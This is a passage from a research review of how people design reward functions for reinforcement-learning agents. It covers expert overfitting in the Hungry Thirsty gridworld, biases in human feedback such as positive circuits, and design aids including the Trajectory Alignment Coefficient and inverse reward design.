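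As Rani and colleagues expected, their participants found goals easier to specify correctly. But the agents in these tasks couldn't get stuck in loops, and nothing happened by chance. In Hungry Thirsty, by contrast, an agent can collect 0.3 at the water forever, which is how P25's reward fails. This difference fits the idea that scoring states is dangerous mainly where the agent can repeat a mildly good state, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The non-experts also weren't especially good at writing rewards, since more than half of those in the main experiment were wrong.

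### Shaping without a need for it

All but two participants tried at least two reward functions, and the average was 4.1. Booth and colleagues broke the transcripts into 990 short summaries and grouped these into themes. They found that people often switched between strategies, including careful reasoning, intuition, random choice and what the researchers call folklore, as when P25 had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important". Half of the participants named a specific error at least once before changing a reward, so trial and error was often more deliberate than the term suggests.

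Of the 30 experts, 29 (97%) shaped their rewards, although all the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward. They might have done better to keep it, since it was the best reward for both PPO and A2C in the simulations.

The experts had some reason to shape the reward, however. They knew from experience that sparse rewards often fail, they had less than an hour, and the instructions highlighted thirst as the main difficulty. Finding out whether the task metric worked as a reward would also have taken several minutes of training. The same preference appears outside this gridworld. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 practitioners chose dense rewards when they tuned a simulated lunar lander, and their weights varied widely too.

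### Whether the experts overfit their rewards

To test for reward overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents with each of DDQN, PPO and A2C, at standard settings, on every reward each expert had tried. They counted an expert's final reward as overfit if, with at least one algorithm, agents trained on another of that expert's rewards got at least 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four more per episode. By this measure, 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfit. The count leaves out eight other experts, who had tried only one reward or submitted one that was invalid even in the easy layouts.

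In their example, P20 tried and rejected a reward, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], that scored 138,092 with DDQN, or about 28 fed steps per episode. P20 submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031, or about one fed step every five episodes.

P20's two rewards describe nearly the same task. Adding 0.05 to each number in the first and multiplying the results by 100 gives [−5, 15, −5, 105], which is almost the second, and neither operation changes the ranking of policies here. The notebook limited rewards to between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.05, so the second reward's much larger numbers probably come from a separate scaling factor, which P25 and P27 both talked about. The size of these numbers is also the most likely reason for the collapse, because a neural network with a fixed learning rate may train badly on targets a hundred times as large. If so, any mistake P20 made was unrelated to what the agent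 should value.

The 68% is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. The test leaves out the algorithm and settings that the expert used, so it can't show that the final reward did better with the expert's own learner, which is half of the definition of overfitting. A person who chose the final reward carelessly would also fail the test just as easily. If someone picks one of four rewards at random, and the three algorithms rank the four independently, the chosen reward will be the best with all three only once in 64 times. The threshold of 20,000 makes the test easier to pass than this, but Booth and colleagues don't report how many random choosers would fail it.

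They chose the threshold themselves, and it is small compared with the noise. One reward in the simulations lost about 93,000 when retested with DDQN. That was an extreme case, but a gap of 20,000 between two ten-run averages may still mean little.

An alternative measure in the appendix averages each reward's score over the three algorithms before comparing rewards. By this measure, 11 of 24 experts (46%) overfit. P28, for instance, submitted a reward that averaged 8,793 after trying one that averaged 35,367. This measure comes closer to the practical question of whether an expert tried a more widely useful reward and passed it over. (The appendix leaves out six people whose rewards were invalid in the easiest layouts, while the main results imply that five were left out.)

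The participants also had little reason to care about other learners, because they submitted the reward and the learner together and their bonus depended on how well the two performed. It therefore made sense to tune one to the other. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, later summarised the finding as showing that experts write rewards with respect to the algorithm. The study supports this more as a description of how the participants worked, since they chose both together, than as a measure of how much harm the practice does.

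### Whether the heatmap helped or misled

All 30 participants had the heatmap, so the study has no comparison group. In the hardest layouts, 47% of the rewards were valid, and the share could have been higher or lower without the map. Booth and colleagues designed the study to observe how experts normally work, not to test the display. They asked participants afterwards whether the notebook lacked any information they had wanted, but the paper gives neither the answers nor how often people consulted each plot.

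The heatmap could have either helped or misled participants. P25's reward should produce a dark patch at the water, which would be a quick clue to the problem. But a dark patch at the food can look like success even if the agent ate little. The curve of fed steps beside the map would correct that impression, so the map may have made little difference to participants who looked at both plots.

No published experiment appears to have isolated how a visitation heatmap affects people who design rewards. Researchers mostly present such displays with their own examples. *HASARD* says its heatmaps help diagnose inefficient or overcautious behaviour, and *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) demonstrates a debugging tool with a sample workflow. Neither paper compares people with and without the display.

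*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) offers the closest comparison, though it tested a different kind of heatmap: saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choices. In the study, 31 students watched two agents play the video game Breakout, first in plain videos and then with saliency maps. One agent had learned to rely on hint pixels added to the screen. After the plain videos, 67.7% of the students thought this agent mainly used the ball, but after seeing the maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. A picture can therefore correct a mistaken idea of what an agent is doing, at least when it shows what people have wrong. However, everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the change may come from a second look. The students also only judged agents and didn't have to change a reward.

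Two other studies offer some evidence of how people use maps and metrics. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) piloted ways to display an agent's route to non-experts. Some participants doubted that the map was useful or easy to use, and they used a slider more often. In the other study, 12 people, mostly novices in the field, tried *MyoInteract* (2026), an interface with sliders for setting up reinforcement learning tasks. Several judged training by success rates, loss curves and the separate parts of the reward, and one asked for a way to connect those metrics with the agent's visible behaviour.

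*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has the most similar setting. It gave 11 practitioners different kinds of help in choosing between reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, some of which Booth and colleagues' participants had written. Its visual aid shows how two reward functions rank the same trajectories, rather than where an agent goes.

A direct test would give some designers the two curves alone, others the curves and an ordinary heatmap, and a third group a separate heatmap for each combination of hunger and thirst. It would need many more than 30 people. If 47% of rewards are valid without the map and 67% are valid with it, an experiment needs about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller benefit would require more people.

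## Experiments on biases in how people judge agents

The experts in the observation study mostly scored each condition by how good it looked, and few mentioned that rewards add up. Controlled experiments have found similar short-sightedness and several other biases in people who train agents by rewarding and punishing them as they act. Most of this evidence is about feedback on behaviour, and only one of the experiments asked people to write the reward numbers themselves. People who adjust reward weights may still be prone to the same errors, because they make similar judgements before changing a number.

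### Mostly positive reward

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reexamined two earlier experiments in which 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game, yet their trainers still gave them more reward than punishment.

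This does little harm if the agent considers only its immediate reward, because it then needs to know only which action earns the most. The trouble starts when the agent plans ahead and the task ends at a goal. As an illustration, suppose a trainer gives +1 for three steps of a four-step loop and −1 for the fourth. The trainer also gives +1 for every step of a ten-step route to the goal, where the run ends. From the start, the two choices have these returns:

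| Discount factor | Walk the loop for ever | Go to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.95 | 10.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 50.8 | 9.6 |

The trainer rewarded the correct route more consistently than the loop, but a far-sighted agent will keep following the loop and never reach the goal. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to add a bonus of more than 45 at the goal to make the agent go there instead.

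To see how often real trainers create positive circuits, researchers recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze. Each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1, using one key for reward and another for punishment. After exclusions, 42 people remained. Agents with higher discount factors reached the water less often, and the difference between 0 and 0.9 was already significant. In 35 of the 42 cases, the rewards the agent had learned from its trainer contained a positive circuit.

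The return can be misleading here, just as it can when a designer plots a learning curve. Knox and Stone also trained new agents on the rewards that the 19 car trainers had given. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 sets of rewards produced the worst possible performance, and agents generally collected more reward as they got worse at the task. (The original trainers had taught short-sighted agents, so they had no reason to avoid loops.)

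Trainers did adapt somewhat to the agent's discount factor. In the maze, everyone whose agent had a discount factor of 0 gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and above most people gave more punishment than reward. One trainer whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 said that only the punishment key seemed to work. How positive people are therefore depends partly on the learner, so the 83% of trainers who created positive circuits is not a rate that would apply to every system.

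Sending the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal removes much of the problem, because the agent can then keep collecting reward. In the example above, repeating the ten-step route forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, about twice as much as the loop. Knox and Stone tested this change with 107 trainers and found that far-sighted agents did as well as short-sighted ones. The far-sighted agents also learned more about the goal itself. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the water, but no agent with γ below 0.9 did.

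The change helped less when the agent couldn't plan thoroughly. If it mostly updated its estimates for nearby cells, those cells soon looked better than distant ones that it still valued at zero, so it stayed nearby. But in a maze with a pit near the start, where runs ended at the pit or the water, the less thorough planners succeeded more often. Knox and Stone suspect this was because they were worse at finding the positive circuits. If a designer reuses a reward with a stronger learner, the new learner may find a positive circuit that the old one missed.

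Positive rewards alone would do no harm in Hungry Thirsty, because adding the same amount to all four rewards doesn't change the best policy. The experts resemble the live trainers more in neglecting how rewards accumulate than in favoring positive numbers. The experts also had a better chance of noticing the error, because they chose the numbers themselves and could add them up, whereas Knox and Stone didn't tell their trainers what each key press was worth.

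Live trainers may not think of reward as something that adds up. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* used a virtual animal-training task to test whether people treat feedback as a quantity for the learner to maximise or as a comment on what the learner has just done. In two experiments, one on isolated actions and one on learning over time, the feedback fitted the second explanation better. Ho, Cushman and colleagues develop the same contrast in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. A reinforcement learning agent will count "good" said four times as four times the reward, even though the trainer doesn't mean it that way.

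### A standard that moves with the agent's skill

Whether people praise or criticise a behaviour can depend on whether it was better or worse than they expected. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. They asked people recruited online to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishments such as scolding) to 50 (rewards such as treats).

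The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. In the first two runs, it crossed the green squares ("bad"), took a safe but roundabout route ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. These are the ratings for its first step in that run:

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Change in the third run | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
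| Bad | Better | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | None | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants all rated the same step in the same place, but the typical rating was positive only when the dog had previously behaved worse. The ratings in that condition differed significantly from those in the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

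They model such feedback with the advantage function, which compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following its current policy, and V(s) is the return it can expect from following that policy from s onward. MacGlashan and colleagues use a case with three actions to explain how the sign of the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), can change. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the agent nearly always picks the worst action, but about −5 once it nearly always picks the best. Praise for the best action also fades, from about 10 to 0, as the agent comes to choose it routinely.

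The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports this exact formula. Under the formula, a dog that behaves as usual should get a rating near zero, but the steady dog got −18.3. Participants may have been annoyed that it took the same detour for a third time despite two runs of feedback. The researchers had also told participants in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the label may explain some of the difference.

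Algorithms designed for a fixed standard can learn poorly when the standard moves. MacGlashan and colleagues simulated feedback that followed the advantage function exactly and ran each algorithm 99 times. Q-learning still did badly after 100 episodes in 14% of runs. TAMER, which treats feedback as a rating of the action, never improved in 29%. Their own algorithm, COACH, which is designed for feedback relative to current behaviour, did best. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can also behave sub-optimally, including with advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

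People may change the kind of feedback they give, as well as whether it is positive or negative. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people each played ten games in which one person taught the other by text message. Teachers began by describing what the learner should look for and evaluated the learner's play more often as scores improved.

A hand-written reward function can't change its standard in this way, but a change in the designer's standard would affect when they revise the function. Suppose two designers each train a car that drives safely but slowly. The designer whose last car crashed keeps the reward, while the one whose last car drove briskly raises the weight on speed, so the same behaviour leads to different rewards. The dog experiment doesn't test this, but it gives designers a reason to compare each new agent with the best earlier one, preferably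 on the task metric, and not just with the last one they watched.

### Assuming that an update helped

A designer who has just changed a weight has reason to hope the next agent will be better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people notice when it is worse. The 280 participants worked with an agent on a grid of coloured balls and lava. The scoring was public: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for green, −2 for red, −3 for lava and −0.1 per step.

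The researchers had trained six agents in advance, each with different weights on those five features. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the current agent and corrected individual actions. A program then proposed, from a set of related agents, the one that agreed most with all the corrections so far. Participants outside the control group could accept or reject it. Their choice was close to a designer's, because the two agents they compared had been trained with different reward weights.

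Participants were randomly divided into four groups:

| Group | People | What they saw after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Both agents on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both agents on a board drawn from a set of 18 |
| Salient contrast | 73 | Both agents on a board where their scores differed most |

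Many updates did help. In the control group, which received every update automatically, 65% raised the average score across the 18 boards. The groups differed most on updates that lowered the average. People in the same-board group rejected only 42.0% of these, fewer than they would have by tossing a coin, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse. The salient-contrast group rejected 72.7%. (The reported test statistic fits 29 of 69 choices and 56 of 77, so the rates rest on fairly few decisions, some of them by the same person.)

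Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors to a tendency to assume that feedback helps. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same-board group had also seen unrepresentative evidence. In the control group, updates improved the score on the corrected board 74% of the time, more often than they improved the average. Some harmful updates looked good on the board people saw, so people could have accepted them without bias. The experiment also had no group that judged updates based on a stranger's corrections, so the results don't show whether people favour the results of their own feedback or new versions in general.

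Either explanation is a reason not to test a revised reward only in the layout that prompted the revision. Designers can easily make this mistake because they want to know whether that particular failure has gone away. The same-board group was better at recognising updates that had helped on the corrected board, with 89.8% correct against 77.7% for the salient-contrast group. A designer could use the same-board display to check the repair and the salient-contrast display to look for damage elsewhere.

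Finding the most informative board requires a score, and the program in this experiment had access to the true one. Designers with a task metric could do the same. Those without one might look for the board where the old and new agents behave most differently, though this experiment didn't test that. The most striking board can also mislead. An update that gains 1 point on 17 boards and loses 5 on the eighteenth is better on average, but the contrast display would show only the loss. This can't have happened very often in the experiment, because the salient-contrast group was also slightly better than the same-board group at judging which updates helped on average.

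The final agents had average scores of 9.77 with salient contrast, 9.02 with random boards and 8.11 in the control group. The control group's lower score can't be attributed to the display alone, because that group also couldn't reject anything. Participants' ratings would not have been a good guide to which display to use, since they were about equally satisfied with the same-board and salient-contrast displays and rated the same-board display higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

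### Mistaken beliefs that look like preferences

A person may want the right thing and still give misleading feedback because they are wrong about how the environment works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang studied this in a randomised experiment with 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University. Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. The elf's goal was the same for everyone, but some participants read that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were safe, while the others read that the ground was slippery and sloped towards the holes.

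Participants then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. They also gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced a new plan. The researchers scored each response by whether it was closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground. They defined the best routes using a reward of −1 per step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for falling into a hole.

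Those numbers illustrate how a program can mistake a false belief for a preference. Suppose the direct route takes 11 steps, six of them beside holes, and a detour takes 17. On stable ground, without discounting, the direct route earns −1 and the detour −7. A person who thinks each step beside a hole carries a one-in-three chance of falling expects to lose about 33 points on the first one alone, so they choose the detour. A program that assumes the person knows the ground is stable needs another explanation for the six extra steps, such as a dislike of edges worth more than 1 point per step beside a hole. If the program infers this dislike, its agent will avoid edges even where everyone knows they are safe.

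Shaheen and colleagues report effects of the instructions that add up to a shift of about one standard deviation in people's feedback. The rated risk of slipping accounted for a little over half of this shift when the pictures showed grass and about a third when they showed ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single rating didn't capture, or people doing what the instructions seemed to call for. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of choices would probably not solve the problem.

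The participants responded reasonably to what they had just read. The experiment shows that beliefs about the environment affect feedback, but it doesn't show how often people hold false beliefs. The instructions were also much blunter than most real misunderstandings. Shaheen and colleagues cite Dandekar and colleagues, who found that beliefs about an agent's abilities also affect which behaviour people prefer.

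Someone who sets reward weights can make this mistake directly by penalizing every step beside a hole. Penalizing falls would be safer, because the agent can learn where falls happen without relying on the designer's beliefs about the ground. A penalty on edges depends on the designer's theory of what causes falls, and the trained agent will avoid edges whether or not that theory is true.

Designers can watch the trained agent, whereas Shaheen and colleagues' participants never saw the elf carry out a plan. But watching may not correct the belief because, as the researchers point out, a cautious person may stop the agent from ever taking the action that would prove them wrong. If a designer penalises edges heavily, the heatmap will show an agent that avoids them and never falls, which looks like evidence that the penalty was needed.

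### Writing rewards and predicting what they do

Rani and colleagues provide the only direct evidence here about people who write reward numbers. In their main experiment, non-experts did better with rewards than with goals, but their impressions pointed the other way:

| | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specifications | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Mental demand (0 to 20) | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Rating of own performance (0 to 20) | 14.2 | 10.2 |
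| Average time (seconds) | 82 | 149 |

Higher performance ratings appear to mean that people thought they had done better. If so, they were more confident with the method they got wrong more often. Most also called goals easier and more intuitive. A designer's feeling that a specification is obviously right may therefore be poor evidence that it is, at least among beginners.

Only one of the 21 correct reward functions was both precise and minimal. Sixteen had more non-zero numbers than the task needed, and four let the agent earn the same reward by behaving in some other way. The extra numbers did no harm in these tasks, but each is one more to reconsider when the task changes.

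Participants in the main experiment gave a number to each combination of a fact and an action, such as leaving the task while holding the suitcase. In another version, 15 new people gave numbers to facts alone, which is closer to the four conditions of Hungry Thirsty. They got 10 of 15 reward functions and 10 of 15 goal lists right. Rani and colleagues conclude that including actions made rewards easier to write. The results don't establish this, because the success rate for rewards was higher without actions (67%) than with them (47%), and the new version used only the navigation task.

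Another 15 people did the reverse task. They saw a correct list of goals or a correct reward function and chose which of three videos it would produce. They were right 42 times out of 45 for goals and 41 out of 45 for rewards, with no significant difference in time or mental demand. Guessing would give about 15 correct answers out of 45, and different people did the writing and the predicting, but the gap between 41 correct predictions and 21 correctly written reward functions is still large. People seem to be much better at recognising what a reward function will produce than at writing one that produces what they want.

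This suggests a simple check before training. The designer can describe several ways the agent might behave, including a few bad ones, and work out which earns the highest return. The participants' job was easier than a designer's would be, however, because the researchers supplied the three candidates and the tasks had no loops. In the observation study, P25 could have used a few lines of arithmetic to compare the returns for staying at the water and for making round trips, but would first have had to think of an agent that never leaves the water.

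## Experiments on aids for people who set weights

Researchers have tested several aids for checking a reward or choosing its weights. The simplest aid scores a reward against recorded runs before anyone trains an agent. Others treat the weights a person writes as evidence of what that person wants.

### Scoring a reward against recorded runs

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced, measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The person says which run in each pair is better, and a program checks whether the reward function gives that run the higher return. The score is

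TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the returns agree with the person, and Q the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs where only the returns tie, and Y the number where only the person is indifferent. This is the tie-corrected version of Kendall's tau that Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

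The table gives the undiscounted returns of four illustrative runs of 200 steps in Hungry Thirsty, with the food five steps from the water. It shows each run's return under P25's reward, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], and under the same reward with the second number, b, lowered to 0.

| Run | Fed steps | Return, b = 0.3 | Return, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten round trips | 100 | 51.5 | 36.5 |
| Five round trips, then staying at the water | 50 | 55.75 | 18.25 |
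| Staying at the water | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Hungry and thirsty throughout | 0 | −200 | −200 |

Someone who cares only about fed steps has no preference between the last two runs, so suppose the person judges only the other five pairs. P25's reward agrees with two of these preferences and disagrees with three, so TAC is (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2. With b = 0, the reward agrees with all five and TAC is 1. The designer finds this out at once, without training an agent. (Ties cost less than disagreements. A reward that agreed on three pairs and tied on two would score 3/√15, or about 0.77.)

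A reward with a perfect score can still favor the wrong behavior. With the food nine steps away, a round trip under the corrected reward has a return of −0.35, while staying at the water has a return of 0. The designer would discover this only by including runs from that layout.

Rescaling the weights doesn't change TAC. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it in endless tasks either, provided the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The person can compare gambles as well as single runs. In one example, arriving by car has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, so a drive with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4. A person would probably rather stay parked than take that drive. The four options form six pairs, and this one disagreement lowers TAC to 0.67. The crash-rate check from the driving audit is the same kind of comparison.

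Ranking runs takes effort, so people who use TAC need to know how few are enough. In a test with 54 Hungry Thirsty rewards, TAC scores based on 12 runs had an average Kendall's tau of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200 runs, and scores based on 25 runs had an average of 0.93. The runs came from partly trained agents of low, medium and high skill, so that they would differ. But all of them used one layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, so the test couldn't detect rewards that fail only when the food is further away.

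### Choosing between two Hungry Thirsty rewards

The same paper tested TAC with 11 practitioners. In each of three conditions, participants made four choices between two reward functions. They had watched 12 runs and seen a ranking of them attributed to a "domain expert" but derived from the task metric. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better on the task metric, averaged over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

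| | Rewards only | With TAC | With TAC and a plot of the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. People also took about half as long with TAC, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

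The study shows that practitioners will follow a good score, but not that they design better rewards. TAC was computed from a ranking by the task metric, and the same metric determined the right answers, so anyone who picked the higher score was likely to do well. A real expert's ranking would be less reliable.

In 11 of the 12 pairs, the wrong option gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and agents trained on it ate on fewer than two steps in 200. Choosing the reward with the lower second number would have been right every time. Yet without TAC, six of the 11 practitioners did no better than guessing, while three made no mistakes. Many practitioners therefore miss the error seen in the observation study even when a correct alternative is beside it, and TAC helps them avoid it.

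### Setting eight weights for a lunar lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which 11 other practitioners set the weights themselves. The agent had to land a spacecraft between two flags. The eight features covered changes in distance, speed, tilt and leg contact; the use of two engines; and crashes and safe landings. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs.

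All participants saw each clip's new return after every change to the weights, and six of them also saw TAC. The other five could have worked out a similar score by counting the pairs on which the returns agreed with the expert, so the experiment tested the benefit of having a program do the counting.

Participants saw the same clips throughout, and only the returns changed. The researchers trained five agents on each person's final reward afterwards, so participants never saw an agent trained on their weights. The study therefore tests tuning against recorded behaviour, not the usual loop of training an agent and watching it.

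| | With TAC (6 people) | Without TAC (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average landing success | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| People whose agents ever landed on the pad | 5 | 1 |
| Workload | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The difference in landing success is large but fragile. A one-sided test gave p = 0.042, and a two-sided test would give about twice that. The control group's average came entirely from one person, whose agents landed on the pad 99% of the time. A second such person would have doubled the average to about 0.4. The difference in the number of adjustments means little, since individuals made from 5 to 89.

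TAC also turned out to be a poor guide to whether a particular reward would work. Two participants, one from each group, submitted similar weights:

| Feature | Without TAC | With TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Change in speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Change in leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
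| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **TAC of the final reward** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| **Landing success** | 0% | 100% |

The reward with the higher score failed completely. The engine penalties are a likely reason, because they apply on every step. If the main engine fires on 200 steps, they add up to 20, twice the reward for a safe landing. They may also have raised the TAC, since the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash anyway. Lunar Lander's standard reward has a TAC of only 0.62, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad every time.

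Another participant in the TAC group set every weight to 0 except the one for a safe landing. This reward had a TAC score of 0.73, meaning it mostly ranked behaviour as the participant would, but agents trained with it landed on the pad only 17% of the time. TAC doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward.

A low score also doesn't show which weight is wrong. One person in each group gave a positive weight to the change in distance, which rewards flying away from the pad. Their final rewards scored 0.41 and 0.42, and none of their agents landed on the pad. The person with TAC had a warning on the screen but stopped after 16 adjustments. A program can search for the weights instead, as Soft-TAC does, but that is a form of preference-based reward learning.

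### Treating written weights as evidence

TAC can penalise bad behaviour only if somebody has a recording of it. Designers often have none, because the situation that would cause the behaviour hasn't come up yet. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by assuming that a written reward is reliable evidence only about the environments in which the designer tested it.

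Write w* for the weights that express what the designer wants and w̃ for the weights the designer wrote. An agent that optimises w̃ in the training environment has expected feature totals μ(w̃), so its behaviour is really worth w*·μ(w̃) to the designer. The method assumes that designers tend to write weights that lead to valuable behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·μ(w̃))

The number β sets how reliable the designer is. At β = 0, the designer writes weights at random, and at a high β the designer nearly always finds the best ones. To get a probability, one divides by the total over all the weights w′ that the designer could have written:

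Z(w*) = Σ exp(β w*·μ(w′))

(For continuous weights, the sum is an integral.) Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w* after seeing w̃, where P(w*) is its probability beforehand:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·μ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

For example, suppose a robot loses 1 per step and can reach its target by an eight-step dirt path or a six-step path that crosses three cells of grass. The designer writes weights that make it take the dirt path. The designer's true penalty for grass is either 0 or 2 per cell, with equal probability, and β = 1. To simplify the calculation, assume the designer could have written only two sets of weights, one for each path.

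| True penalty per grass cell | Value of dirt path | Value of grass path | Probability of writing the weights for dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −6 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −8 | −12 | 0.98 |

The probability that the designer dislikes grass rises from 0.5 to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or about 0.89.

Suppose the robot will later encounter lava, which the training environment doesn't contain. The designer never thought of lava, so its written weight is 0. The lava total is 0 on both paths, so the true lava weight doesn't affect any number in the table. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the true penalty for lava was 10 per cell, there is still a 10% chance. The method treats the written 0 as no evidence about the true weight, whereas a robot that took the reward literally would treat lava as harmless.

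The robot still has to act under this uncertainty. Suppose it can reach the target in five steps by crossing two cells of lava, or in eight steps by going round. The expected value of crossing is −5 − 0.1 × 20 = −7, which is better than the −8 for going round, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. Crossing is then worth −25, so the robot goes round.

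The same approach can prevent some loopholes. If two sensors always agree during training, the designer's weights can't show which one matters. When the sensors later disagree about a cell, a cautious robot heads for a target that both recognise.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated gridworlds where lava appeared only after training. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the robots had no lava feature and perceived terrain only through 50 noisy measurements. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the types the designer knew. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The robots using the method had a harder inference problem, because they had to find a linear reward that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's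 terrain labels and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

These experiments involved no people, so they don't test the assumption that designers write weights that work in training. The researchers acknowledge that caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava.

Even perfect testing in an environment leaves some preferences hidden. *Active Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of Alice, who is tuning a flight-shopping agent and would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She stops changing the weights once the agent picks the best flight, a $7 nonstop. Her reward function shows only that this flight is best, not how she would choose between the others, so the method offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. With the first, the agent would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with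 the second, an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, which reveals her dislike of overnight flights before the agent makes a bad purchase.

Comparing candidate rewards in pairs, including the inferior ones, can reveal more than asking only for the best. With three candidates, picking the best has three possible answers, but pairwise comparisons can establish any of six rankings. In simulations, offering small sets of rewards worked better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Another version asks the designer to set one or a few weights while the program holds the rest fixed. Both versions have only been tested on simulated designers, whose errors matched the model's assumptions exactly.

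### Tuning one environment at a time

A change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, then combine them. Each reward is evidence about the same true weights, so the method multiplies the terms from inverse reward design:

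P(w* | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w*) × Πᵢ exp(β w*·μᵢ(w̃ᵢ)) / Zᵢ(w*)

This differs from averaging the weights. Suppose only the ratio of two weights matters, and that ratios from 1 to 5 give the right behaviour in one environment and ratios from 4 to 10 in another. The designer might choose 1.5 in the first and 9.5 in the second. Their average, 5.5, fails in the first environment. The formula uses the behaviour each reward produced, and any ratio from 1 to 5 would have produced the same behaviour as 1.5 in the first environment. If the designer is reliable, the formula therefore puts most of the probability on ratios between 4 and 5, which work in both environments.

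Ratner and colleagues compared this method with ordinary tuning across all the environments at once. Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set terrain weights for five gridworlds, and another 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Everyone tried both methods. The researchers measured regret in environments the participants had not seen. Regret is the amount by which the resulting behaviour fell short of the best possible return.

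Averaged over the two studies, people took 51.4% less time with separate rewards, rated ease of use 84.6% higher, and produced rewards with 69.8% lower regret. Some of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than the separate tuning, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the jointly tuned rewards. This reduced regret in the gridworlds, but separate tuning still did significantly better in both studies.

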